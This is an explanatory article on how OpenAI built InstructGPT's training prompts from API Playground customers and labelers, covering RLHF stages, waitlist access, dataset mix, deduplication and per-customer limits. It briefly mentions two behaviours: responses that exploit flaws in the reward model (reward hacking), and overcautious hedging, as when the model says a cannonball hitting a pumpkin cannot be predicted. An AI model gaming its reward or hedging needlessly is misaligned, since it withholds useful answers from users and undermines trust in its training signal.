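# The prompts behind InstructGPT: how requests from early OpenAI API customers became training data

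## Where prompts enter the training of InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a family of language models that the American company OpenAI announced on 27 January 2022. OpenAI made them by training GPT-3, its large language model from 2020, further to follow written instructions. This training used prompts, the texts that people submit to a language model for a response. Most of the prompts came from customers of the OpenAI API, a paid interface through which outside developers send text to the company's models. The rest came from labelers, about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired to write and judge answers.

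GPT-3 needed the extra training because it had learned only to predict the next word of internet text, so it continues whatever it is given. To get a summary or a translation, a user has to arrange the text so that the wanted answer is the likely continuation, often by putting a few worked examples first (a "few-shot" prompt). A bare instruction can fail, as in an example from *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's 2022 blog post announcing the new models. The prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same sort, to explain gravity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since such a sentence could easily appear in a list of exercises. InstructGPT instead began to explain that people went to the moon.

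*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. The last and most compute-intensive stage of training took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI therefore said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and has limited power to add new ones. If that is right, the choice of prompts largely determines which abilities the training brings out.

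The formulas below apply to the research models in the paper. The models that customers could use on the API in January 2022 were trained on the same human data but with a slightly different method, according to a footnote to the blog post.

### The three stages

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a labeler reads a prompt and writes the answer the model ought to give. Training then raises the probability that the model produces that answer when it receives that prompt. Some prompts contain no instruction, only the opening of a story or a few examples of a pattern. OpenAI therefore asked labelers to infer what the writer wanted and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear.

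The second stage produces a separate model, the reward model, whose only job is to put a number on a response. For each prompt, language models (mostly SFT models) write between four and nine responses, and a labeler ranks them. The prompt is now the occasion for a comparison, and the labeler adds a ranking. Ouyang and colleagues train the reward model by making this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\big(\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big)\Big]$$

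Here *x* is a prompt, and *y_w* and *y_l* are the responses the labeler ranked higher and lower in a pair. The reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x* is *r_θ(x, y)*, where *θ* stands for the model's parameters. *K* is the number of responses ranked, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs they form, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, with *σ*(0) = 0.5. *E* means an average over *D*, the dataset of human comparisons.

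If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, *σ*(2) is about 0.88 and the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. The pair adds 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower. The loss therefore falls as the scores agree more closely with the labelers' rankings.

When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example and put 64 prompts in each batch. The fraction in front of the formula offsets the larger number of pairs in a longer ranking, so a prompt with nine ranked responses gets no more weight than one with four. The weight of each kind of prompt in training therefore depends on how many prompts of that kind the dataset holds.

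The third stage uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The training program draws a customer's prompt at random, the language model writes one response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Labelers add nothing here. Their earlier rankings act through the reward model, and the prompt alone decides what the model practises on. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each came up roughly eight times. In the arXiv version, Ouyang and colleagues give the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

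$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}}}\Big[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta \log\big(\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\Big[\log\big(\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}$, with parameters *φ*, and $\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response *y* after prompt *x*. The SFT model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, stays fixed as a point of comparison. The first term inside the bracket is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which guards against responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. The coefficient *β* sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI set it to 0.02, so a response that is a thousand times more likely under the new model than under the SFT model loses about 0.14 points.

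In the last term, *x* is a passage from $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, the text on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3, rather than a customer's prompt. The term rewards the model for still predicting such text well, and its weight *γ* was 27.8. OpenAI also trained models with *γ* set to 0, but the name InstructGPT in the paper normally refers to those trained with the term.

### Why the mix of prompts matters

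The symbol $D_{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}}$ packs two steps into one: take a prompt from the dataset, then let the current model write the response. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, write the steps separately, with *x* drawn from the source dataset and *y* from the model. In that notation it is plain that the reward-model loss and the main part of the PPO objective are both averages over a collection of prompts. (InstructGPT used different collections for the two stages.)

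An average over prompts can be sorted by kind of request. Let *p_k* be the share of prompts of kind *k*, and *J_k* the model's average result on that kind, meaning score less penalty. The first part of the PPO objective is then

$$p_1 J_1 + p_2 J_2 + p_3 J_3 + \dots$$

and each kind of request counts in proportion to its share. A kind with a share of zero has no term in the sum.

In an invented dataset, 90% of the prompts ask for stories and 10% ask questions about code. A model starts with an average result of 1.0 on both kinds of prompt.

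| Change to the model | Stories (90%) | Code (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Gain of 0.5 on stories | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| Gain of 0.5 on code | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Gain of 0.2 on stories, loss of 1.0 on code | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.08 |

An improvement on stories raises the average nine times as much as the same improvement on code. The last row is more worrying because a small gain on stories outweighs a loss five times as large on code, and training that optimizes only the average will favor this trade-off. If the dataset held no code questions, even a large loss on code would not affect this part of the objective.

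OpenAI found that with *γ* at 0, training on customers' prompts made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Adding the pretraining term, which put a second kind of text into the objective, reversed most of these losses. The final model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests.

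Counting the training prompts of each kind doesn't fully show what the model learned, because the same parameters serve every request, and what the model learns from stories can carry over to code. Ouyang and colleagues found signs of this. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of the training data, yet InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The evidence is thin, because they chose the example prompts to illustrate the point and did not count successes. The sample answer about code is also not quite correct, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

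InstructGPT's training also failed to carry over to some prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The researchers suspected that it accepts false premises because few training prompts contained one. They thought that training on prompts designed to provoke such errors would greatly reduce the problem, but the paper reports no test of this.

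Later work suggests that the dependence on training prompts persists. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, start from the observation that models do well on prompts like those in their training data, while small changes of wording, format or language can cause large failures, especially in reasoning over several steps. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for the method of stages two and three.)

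Mandal and colleagues propose averaging over the worst mix within a set distance of the dataset's mix, instead of over the dataset's mix itself. If that distance allows the 90:10 mix above to move to 80:20, the exchange in the last row of the table yields 0.96, less than the starting 1.00, and training would reject it. In their experiments, this made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data on average, with marked gains on some tasks, such as reasoning. But the algorithm only reweights examples already in the dataset, so it cannot add a kind of request that nobody submitted.

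### Whose requests and whose preferences

The "human feedback" used to train InstructGPT came from labelers, who decided which answers were good, rather than from the customers who used the model. Customers' requests made up most of the prompts overall. Labelers wrote most of the prompts for the SFT stage, while customers supplied most of those for the reward model and all of those for PPO.

One sample prompt in the paper, which OpenAI's researchers made up to resemble real ones, asks for a creative Facebook advertisement aimed at parents. A customer who submits such a request helps make advertising copy one of the tasks the model is trained on. Whether the model learns to write restrained or pushy advertisements depends on the responses that labelers write and rank. The customer has no part in the ranking, and the labelers cannot ask what the customer had in mind. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge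 that a labeler may read a prompt differently from how its writer intended.

OpenAI's researchers also influenced the preferences by writing the labelers' instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Independently of the customers' prompts, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, and to reverse that order in the final evaluations.

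Faults in the finished model can come from the prompts or from the labelers' rankings. The authors trace the false-premise errors to the prompts, but they suspect that the model's habit of hedging arose because labelers, whom they had instructed to reward humility about uncertain matters, ranked cautious answers too high. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, for example, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. If both guesses are right, the first fault calls for new prompts and the second for new instructions to labelers. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) also names shifts in prompts and shifts in preferences as distinct challenges for RLHF.

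OpenAI tested the influence of the labelers' preferences more directly. The researchers hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. They also divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Both results suggest that the model had learned more than the preferences of particular contractors. They provide little evidence about the influence of the requests, because the prompts still came from the same source.

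The closest thing to a test of whether the customer requests mattered is a comparison with two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each, about 75 times as many as the 13,000 or so prompts used for the SFT model. Both resulting models still did slightly worse than the SFT model on prompts from API customers. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the public collections favouring tasks a computer can mark, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because the example answers in FLAN and T0 also came from sources other than OpenAI's labelers.

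## Who could submit prompts: the API waitlist and the Playground

The comparison with FLAN and T0 used API customers' requests as the standard for what people want from a language model. Those customers were a selected group, because OpenAI decided who could have an account for most of the project. Their text could enter the training data only if they typed it into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, with an InstructGPT model selected.

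### From private beta to open sign-up

OpenAI launched the API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial limited to customers it had approved. OpenAI (2020) explained in the launch announcement that it could not foresee every use of the technology, and that an API let it widen access gradually, while a published model could not be taken back. Vanian reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (2020) that the first testers included the legal technology company Casetext, the discussion site Reddit, Middlebury College and Latitude, which makes the game AI Dungeon.

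Everyone else had to join a waitlist. OpenAI began sending invitations within weeks, according to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up of early experiments. By 22 September, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft, it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API. Academics could apply through a separate programme, which also had tens of thousands of applicants by mid-September, but OpenAI was starting with a very limited number of researchers.

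The researchers trained InstructGPT only on prompts that customers had sent to early InstructGPT models. The first of these models became available in January 2021, according to a footnote in OpenAI's blog post, so the training data included nothing that customers typed in 2020. The prompts came from customers who had access from January 2021 onwards.

In March 2021, nine months after the launch, OpenAI counted more than 300 apps running on GPT-3 and "tens of thousands" of developers building on the API. The previous September, it had also put the number of applications for access in the tens of thousands. Either figure could mean 20,000 or 90,000, so OpenAI may have admitted most applicants or only a fraction of them.

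OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, letting developers in supported countries sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). It announced InstructGPT ten weeks later. Even if the researchers kept collecting prompts until the announcement, the waitlist was in force for about ten of the roughly twelve months when they could have collected them.

### The steps between a person and the dataset

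People could learn about the API from videos of early GPT-3 prototypes, which spread on Twitter, Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, according to *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* (2020) by the email-writing start-up Flowrite. In the arXiv version, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "the initial seeds for this waitlist were OpenAI employees", and that this biased the eventual group of customers towards OpenAI's own networks.

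"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" doesn't explain how the waitlist was seeded or how many people joined it that way. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September 2020, so people its staff knew personally were probably a small part of the list. The bias toward employees' networks could still have lasted if those people got access earlier, or if they told others in the same line of work.

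Applicants then filled in a form. The version Flowrite reproduces asked how they or their organisation might want to use the API, and invited thoughts on the benefits and risks. In *How Did We Get Private Beta Access in GPT-3 Within 1 Day?*, Farhan describes his marketing start-up's answer to another question, about ideas the applicant would be excited to build. He treated it as an elevator pitch, with a problem, a solution and a selling point. Someone who only wanted help with letters could apply, but the form suited people with a product in mind.

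OpenAI also asked labelers to write some of their prompts to match uses that applicants had described on their waitlist forms. An applicant's idea could therefore reach InstructGPT's training data even if the applicant never got an account.

OpenAI then chose among the applicants but did not publish its criteria. Garg writes in *How to get access to OpenAI GPT-3 API?* that staff reviewed applications by hand. He heard nothing after applying in July 2020, applied again in January and had access the next day. He advised applicants to use a work email address rather than a Gmail one, describe an interesting idea, and message OpenAI employees on Twitter if the wait was long. Flowrite and Farhan's company both emailed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Flowrite got access five days after applying, and Farhan's company waited one day, according to the title of his piece.

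All three accounts come from people who succeeded, and two come from start-ups promoting themselves, so we can't tell from them how much a personal email helped. Others may have written to Brockman and heard nothing. But if direct contact helped, it favoured people who knew whom to contact and could make a pitch in English, which would have worsened the bias towards OpenAI's networks. OpenAI also offered API access through other routes, such as hackathons, especially those on themes like healthcare, education and climate.

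Access also depended on where a person lived, since the November 2021 announcement opened the API only to supported countries. In a March 2022 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why GPT-3 api login is blocked in my country?*, Abel1011 (2022) hoped that OpenAI would soon add Peru. It is unclear whether applicants on the earlier waitlist faced the same list of countries. In March 2021 OpenAI said that most of its developers were in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. This leaves out South America and Africa, but the four listed regions contain most of the world's people, so the statement hardly narrows down who the customers were.

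OpenAI's rules also limited what approved customers could ask for. From the start, the company cut off customers who used the API for spam or harassment. When it dropped the waitlist, it published a longer list of banned content, including adult material and text for political campaigns. Some customers surely broke the rules, but a person who wanted a language model mainly for erotic fiction had good reason not to say so on the application, and perhaps not to apply at all. In its blog post, OpenAI lists the preferences implicit in its API policies among the influences on the model.

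Once admitted to the API, a customer had to open the Playground and switch to an InstructGPT model. GPT-3 remained the default until January 2022, so throughout 2021 customers had to select the newer models themselves. This choice affected how they wrote. Ouyang and colleagues observe that customers did not often give instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models, and illustrate the difference with made-up prompts. In a GPT-3 sample, the customer writes "Baby name ideas for a boy", then a numbered list with Alfred and Theo filled in and the third place empty. In an InstructGPT sample, the customer simply asks for ten science fiction books to read next. The dataset therefore contains requests from customers who knew, or at least hoped, that the model would follow an instruction. Customers who already had prompts that worked well on GPT-3 had less reason to switch.

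### Playground prompts and production traffic

An application is "in production" when real users rely on it. Its software sends text to the API automatically, usually by inserting new data into a fixed template. Viable, an application OpenAI described in March 2021, used GPT-3 to summarise customer feedback for other companies. A tool like this might send the same instruction thousands of times a day with different reviews each time, without the reviewers ever seeing the prompt or the developer seeing most of the answers.

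In the Playground, a person types a prompt, reads the response and often changes the wording to see what happens. OpenAI recommended it as an easy place to build prototypes, and some of the sample prompts in the paper look like prototypes. One sets up a conversation between a human and a friendly AI assistant, which the human ends by asking to cancel a subscription. A developer was probably playing the customer to test a support bot. The request for science fiction books could easily come from someone who wanted a book to read. Ouyang and colleagues modelled both samples on real prompts, but they did not estimate how many prompts were tests and how many were requests for the customer's own use.

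OpenAI used only Playground prompts, saying it could more easily obtain informed consent there. This excluded most API use. In March 2021 the API was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, roughly a thousand times the total length of the customer prompts in the PPO training set, which come to about 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The comparison is inexact because the first figure counts the models' output and the second counts customers' input.

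Leaving out production traffic probably made the collection more varied, since a sample drawn in proportion to traffic would have contained many near-copies of the templates used by a few busy applications. But it also left the data with almost nothing written directly by end users, the people who use a customer's product. A developer testing a support bot has to guess what an angry subscriber would write, and the guess is likely to be shorter, politer and better spelled than a real message.

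Developers could also write Playground prompts before OpenAI had approved an application for launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), a developer needed one approval to experiment and a second to launch an application until November 2021, when the waitlist ended but the second requirement remained. The dataset could therefore include prompts for products that OpenAI later rejected or that nobody finished. There must have been many of these. Even if "tens of thousands" of developers meant only 20,000, there were more than 60 for each of the 300 or so applications, so most account holders can't have had a live product of their own.

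OpenAI also supplied some of the wording that people used in the Playground. Its prompt library had examples for dozens of tasks, such as correcting grammar or extracting airport codes, which customers could open directly in the Playground. Even customers who adapted an example instead of running it unchanged were starting from OpenAI's idea of what the model was for.

Early in the project, the researchers asked labelers to judge whether each output was potentially harmful. They stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the output, especially since the prompts came from the Playground rather than from working products.

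Readers can easily miss the distinction because the documents differ in how clearly they make it. The arXiv version states that the researchers used no data from customers using the API in production. The main text of the blog post refers to prompts that customers submitted to the API, and only a footnote narrows this to the Playground. In the dataset section of the NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues call the source "a commercial language model API" and the customers "users". Someone who reads only that section could reasonably think the prompts came from the general public or from finished products.

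### Were the customers mostly developers?

The way people got access suggests that the early customers were mostly developers. The product was a programming interface, OpenAI asked applicants what they wanted to build, and it announced the InstructGPT beta on a Slack channel for developers. OpenAI's employees, who seeded the waitlist, presumably also knew a lot of programmers.

OpenAI used "developer" for anyone who built something on its platform, whatever their job. In March 2021 it reported that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, and that for several of them the API was their first experience of programming. The same post quoted Abran Maldonado of Create Labs, who had worked with many first-time developers and found that the most successful were great communicators. OpenAI had an interest in making its product sound easy, and "many" is imprecise,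 but the report suggests that professional programmers did not make up almost the entire customer base.

The Playground required no code. A marketing manager with an account could paste in a product description and ask for an advertisement. On the form that developers filled in before launching an application, OpenAI told people without a company to write "Personal Usage" in the company field.

OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its customers by occupation, country and age. The arXiv version of the paper has an appendix on the demographics of the labelers, but nothing comparable on the customers. The description "developer-heavy" is therefore a plausible inference from how people got access, and nobody outside OpenAI can say what share of the customers were developers.

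The training data held little code, even though developers were submitting prompts. None of the ten use-case categories that Ouyang and colleagues used is for programming, and the one sample prompt that contains code asks which language it is in. Developers also build tools for people who don't program. A programmer working on an advertising tool, for example, might submit requests for advertisements. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of products and partnerships, told Axios that customers' applications included "a lot of copywriting".

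### Did Codex draw the code requests away?

The shortage of code is still surprising, because early GPT-3 users were excited about generating it. Dynamically Typed found that many of the first demonstrations generated some form of code. In one, Sharif Shameem described a web page's layout in words and his app produced the code. *Generation Text*, another report on the beta testers, lists computer code alongside business memos, blog posts and tweets.

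One possible explanation is that programmers were using Codex, a separate model for turning ordinary language into code, which OpenAI opened in private beta in August 2021. Codex was a version of GPT-3 with further training, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, and it also powered GitHub's coding assistant Copilot (SiliconANGLE, 2021). Prompts sent to Codex could not end up in the InstructGPT data, because the researchers collected only prompts sent to InstructGPT models.

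Codex probably drew away some code requests, but that can't fully explain why they were rare. Customers had been using InstructGPT models for about seven months before the Codex beta began, and unless most of the prompts came later, code requests must have been rare in those months too. OpenAI has not published the dates of the prompts or counts of code requests before and after August, so the size of the effect is unknown.

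Other causes may have mattered as much. The early demonstrations are a poor guide to ordinary use because people share what looks impressive, and a working web page looks more impressive than a product description. Customers who wanted code before August 2021 may also have stayed with plain GPT-3, where they already had prompts that worked. And some code requests may have dropped out after customers submitted them, because OpenAI generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. Skipping would have reduced the amount of code in the data that labelers had to answer or rank, but not in the PPO prompts, which needed no labels.

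## How the three training datasets were assembled

OpenAI asked labelers to write the first prompts for training InstructGPT because it had so few instructions from customers. Customers couldn't send instructions to an InstructGPT model until OpenAI had built one, and people who used the ordinary GPT-3 had learned to give it text to continue. They had little reason to write instructions as long as instructions failed. Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, summarises a talk by Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author, who said that getting GPT-3 to work reliably enough for a commercial product took a surprising amount of effort, and that developers might sometimes never manage it.

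### The labelers' prompts

Labelers wrote three kinds of prompts, which Ouyang and colleagues call plain, few-shot and user-based. For plain prompts, labelers could make up any tasks, as long as the tasks varied.

A user-based prompt began with an application to the API waitlist. To keep applicants anonymous, OpenAI had a separate labeler read a list of applications and turn them into vague, general tasks, leaving out anything specific to one application. As a hypothetical example, a plan for an app that answers tenants' complaints about a named letting agency might have become "reply politely to a complaint". This protected the applicants but removed details that would have made the prompts resemble what they would type. The user-based prompts therefore reflect the kinds of product applicants had in mind, but the wording came from labelers who had never spoken to them.

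For a few-shot prompt, the labeler wrote an instruction and several pairs of queries and responses. OpenAI could turn one such set into many training items. Suppose a labeler writes the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and adds four tweets, A to D, each marked positive or negative. Each tweet can take a turn as the question, with the other three serving as worked examples:

| Training item | Worked examples in the prompt | Tweet left for the model | Answer the model learns to give |
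|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D | A | Sentiment of A |
| 2 | A, C, D | B | Sentiment of B |
| 3 | A, B, D | C | Sentiment of C |
| 4 | A, B, C | D | Sentiment of D |

In general, *K* pairs yield *K* training items, each with *K* − 1 worked examples. The real number may have been higher, because elsewhere in the same appendix Ouyang and colleagues describe sampling different sets of examples for the same instruction. With four pairs, each tweet could follow any of the eight possible selections from the other three (including the empty one), which would make 32 items. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many items a typical instruction produced or how many prompts there were of each kind.

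The lengths of the prompts and answers suggest that few-shot prompts made up much of the labelers' contribution. In the SFT data, labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and the answers to them 38, while customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens and the answers to them 88. A few-shot prompt is long because it includes worked examples, and its answer can be as short as a one-word label.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on these prompts, using supervised fine-tuning alone, and released it to customers in January 2021. Customers now had a model that accepted instructions, and OpenAI took its prompts from them for most of the project. The NeurIPS version of the paper omits this history and lists the same three kinds of prompt without explaining why OpenAI needed them. The labelers' prompts came first, but a reader of that version could easily assume they were added to an existing collection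 of customer prompts.

The order may also have affected what customers asked. They were using a model trained on tasks that labelers had thought up, and they could see which requests it handled well. Some probably stopped making the kinds of request it handled badly. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how often this happened.

### Who wrote the prompts in each dataset

The training sets differ sharply in where their prompts came from:

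| Training set | Written by labelers | Written by customers | Total | Customer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 80% |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 100% |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set, according to the dataset sizes in the paper's appendix. OpenAI's other descriptions can give the impression that most of these prompts came from customers. Its blog post says that it first collected demonstrations on prompts submitted to its API, and does not mention prompts written by labelers. In the main text of the NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues refer to "a small number of labeler-written prompts". That is a fair enough description of the three training sets combined, where labelers wrote about 23% of the prompts.

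The appendix attributes this imbalance to how labelers worked at the start of the project. They used an interface that required a general template instruction and examples, and OpenAI built several SFT items from each instruction.

For this reason, the 11% figure probably understates customers' share of the variety. If a typical instruction had produced ten items, the labelers' 11,295 prompts would have come from about 1,130 instructions, fewer than the 1,430 prompts from customers. Customers' prompts also received longer answers. Multiplying average length by number of prompts suggests that about 22% of the answer text in the SFT data responded to customers. Still, most of the answers the model learned to imitate were for tasks that labelers had made up.

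The proportions are nearly reversed in the reward-model set, where most of the 33,207 prompts came from customers. Each prompt had 6 to 36 pairs of responses, so the set contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Labelers wrote a fifth of the prompts, so the reward model learned what a good response looks like partly from tasks that no customer had submitted.

PPO used only customers' prompts. Each prompt came up about eight times, and the model wrote a new response each time, whereas repeated passes over the SFT data reuse the same examples.

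OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models on the SFT data for two passes, or about 25,000 examples, and then ran 256,000 rounds of PPO. (The separate SFT model used for comparison had sixteen passes.) An example and a round are different things, so these numbers don't show how much each stage influenced the models. The SFT stage also had a lasting effect, because PPO penalised the models for drifting away from what they had learned there. The models therefore started from the labelers' prompts, but most of their training used customers' requests.

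### Duplicates

OpenAI did not use customers' prompts in the proportions in which they arrived. It removed near-copies, limited how many prompts any one customer could contribute, and kept some customers' prompts out of training altogether. The two versions of the paper disagree about how this worked, and the arXiv version also disagrees with itself:

| Step | arXiv, main text | arXiv, appendix | NeurIPS, main text | NeurIPS, appendix |
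|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts count as duplicates | Those with a long opening in common | Those with a long opening in common | No rule given | Those entirely contained in another prompt |
| Limit on prompts | 200 per user ID | Roughly 200 per organisation | None given | Roughly 200 per organisation |
| How OpenAI separated training from test data | By user ID | By organisation | By user | By organisation |

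The two rules for finding duplicates sound alike but can give different results. Here are some pairs of prompts that a customer might plausibly have submitted:

| Pair of prompts | Long opening in common? | One contained in the other? |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed request for an advertisement, sent again with a different product at the end | Yes | No |
| A conversation with a chatbot, sent again after one more exchange | Yes | Yes |
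| A long article followed by a request for a summary, then the same article followed by a question | Yes | No |
| A question, then the same question with a sentence of background in front | No | Yes |

A developer who tried an advertising template on fifty products would produce fifty prompts with the same opening. The rule in the arXiv version would treat them as duplicates if the shared text was long enough, while the rule in the NeurIPS appendix would keep them all. But the arXiv rule would also discard one of two different tasks because both began with the same text, as with the article in the third row.

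OpenAI may have used both rules and mentioned one in each version, or it may have corrected a mistake. It calls the procedure heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb. It does not define a "long" opening or explain which of two duplicates it kept, so it is hard to know how many lightly edited templates remained in the training data.

OpenAI can hardly have applied its rule for removing near-copies, whichever it was, to the labelers' few-shot items in the same way as to the customers' data. All the items built from one instruction begin with that instruction, and many also share worked examples. OpenAI created these near-copies on purpose, which makes sense given how little instruction data it had at the start, but they are another reason to be careful about comparing the two counts directly.

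### The limit of 200 prompts

The limit prevented a few heavy users from taking over the dataset. Its effect is easiest to see in an invented population of 1,101 customers:

| Customers | Prompts before the limit | Share | Prompts after the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 customer with 10,000 prompts | 10,000 | 59% | 200 | 3% |
| 100 customers with 50 each | 5,000 | 29% | 5,000 | 69% |
| 1,000 customers with 2 each | 2,000 | 12% | 2,000 | 28% |
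| All | 17,000 | 100% | 7,200 | 100% |

Without a limit, the largest customer supplies 59% of the prompts. If that customer requested only job advertisements, they would make up at least 59% of the average that training is meant to raise. With the limit, they could make up as little as 3%. The limit leaves 9,800 prompts unused, more than half of the original collection.

Customers still have unequal weight under the limit. The hundred medium-sized customers are 9% of all customers but supply 69% of the prompts that remain after the limit. Each supplies 25 times as many prompts as a customer with two. To weight customers equally, OpenAI would have had to take the same number of prompts from each customer or give less weight to each prompt from a busy one.

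The limit's effect also depends on whether it applied to users or to organisations. Suppose the 10,000 prompts came from ten colleagues at one company, who wrote 1,000 each. A limit of 200 per organisation would keep 200 of them, as in the table, while a limit of 200 per user would keep 2,000, which would make up 22% of the dataset. If nearly all customers worked alone, the two limits would have had much the same effect, but OpenAI has not published the number of users per organisation.

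The paper does not give the order of the steps, which could also change the result. A customer with 1,000 prompts, 900 of them near-copies, might have about 100 left if OpenAI removed the copies first, but only about 20 if OpenAI picked 200 prompts at random and then removed the copies.

### The limit on length

The models could handle about 2,000 tokens at a time, counting the prompt and the response together. In the training appendix, the researchers state that they also removed prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and limited responses to the same length. But their table of prompt lengths includes a prompt of 2,048 tokens in the SFT training set, which would leave no room for a response, as well as one of 2,032 in the reward-model set and one of 2,044 in the PPO set.

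The table's counts match the dataset sizes exactly, so it can't describe a larger collection from before the final selection. The filter may have run later, when the training program loaded the prompts. If so, the models trained on somewhat fewer prompts than the published totals.

The 1,000-token limit could have removed at most about 3,100 of the 31,144 PPO prompts. Those prompts averaged 166 tokens, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 278, so the limit is three standard deviations above the average. In any set of numbers, at most 1/(1 + 3²), or a tenth, can be that far above the average. The limit could have removed a larger share of the SFT prompts, which were longer, but at least three quarters of them would have passed because three quarters had 632 tokens or fewer.

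### How many customers contributed

The last column below estimates the number of customers behind each dataset, which OpenAI did not publish. Each estimate is the number of customer prompts divided by the average number of prompts per customer, both of which OpenAI published.

| Dataset | Customer prompts | Prompts per customer | Inferred number of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT training | 1,430 | 1.65 | about 870 |
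| SFT validation | 103 | 1.87 | about 55 |
| Reward-model training | 26,584 | 5.35 | about 5,000 |
| Reward-model validation | 14,399 | 27.96 | about 515 |
| PPO training | 31,144 | 6.01 | about 5,200 |
| PPO validation | 16,185 | 31.55 | about 513 |
| Test | 3,196 | 1.81 | about 1,770 |

(Researchers use validation data to compare models during development and test data to measure the finished model.)

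The calculation assumes that the averages exclude prompts written by labelers, and the reward-model validation set supports this. That set includes 3,488 labeler prompts. If they were counted, no whole number of customers would give the average of 27.96 prompts per customer, whereas 515 customers give that figure, after rounding, when they are excluded. It is still unclear whether a "customer" here is a user or an organisation.

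The reward-model and PPO sets have almost the same number of customers in both training and validation, so they probably drew on the same people. They may also have shared many prompts, in which case the reward-model set could be smaller because labelers skipped requests that were unclear or beyond their expertise. In total, OpenAI trained on somewhere between a little over 31,000 different customer prompts, if the two sets overlapped heavily, and about 59,000, if they did not overlap at all.

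About 5,000 customers contributed prompts to the PPO training set, far more than the 40 or so labelers but a small part of the API's customers. On a low reading, OpenAI's March 2021 count was 20,000 developers, so if each customer in the data was one developer, no more than about a quarter of developers contributed.

The averages don't show how unevenly those customers contributed. If 100 of the customers whose prompts were used in PPO training had reached the limit of 200, they would have supplied 20,000 of the 31,144 prompts, nearly two thirds. The other 5,100 or so customers would have averaged about two prompts each. A far more even spread would fit the published figures equally well.

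### Keeping customers apart

OpenAI split the prompts into training, validation and test sets by customer, so that all of a customer's prompts went into the same set. A random split might have put one version of a customer's request in the training set and a slightly different version in the test set. Good test results would then have shown only that the model had learned that customer's habits.

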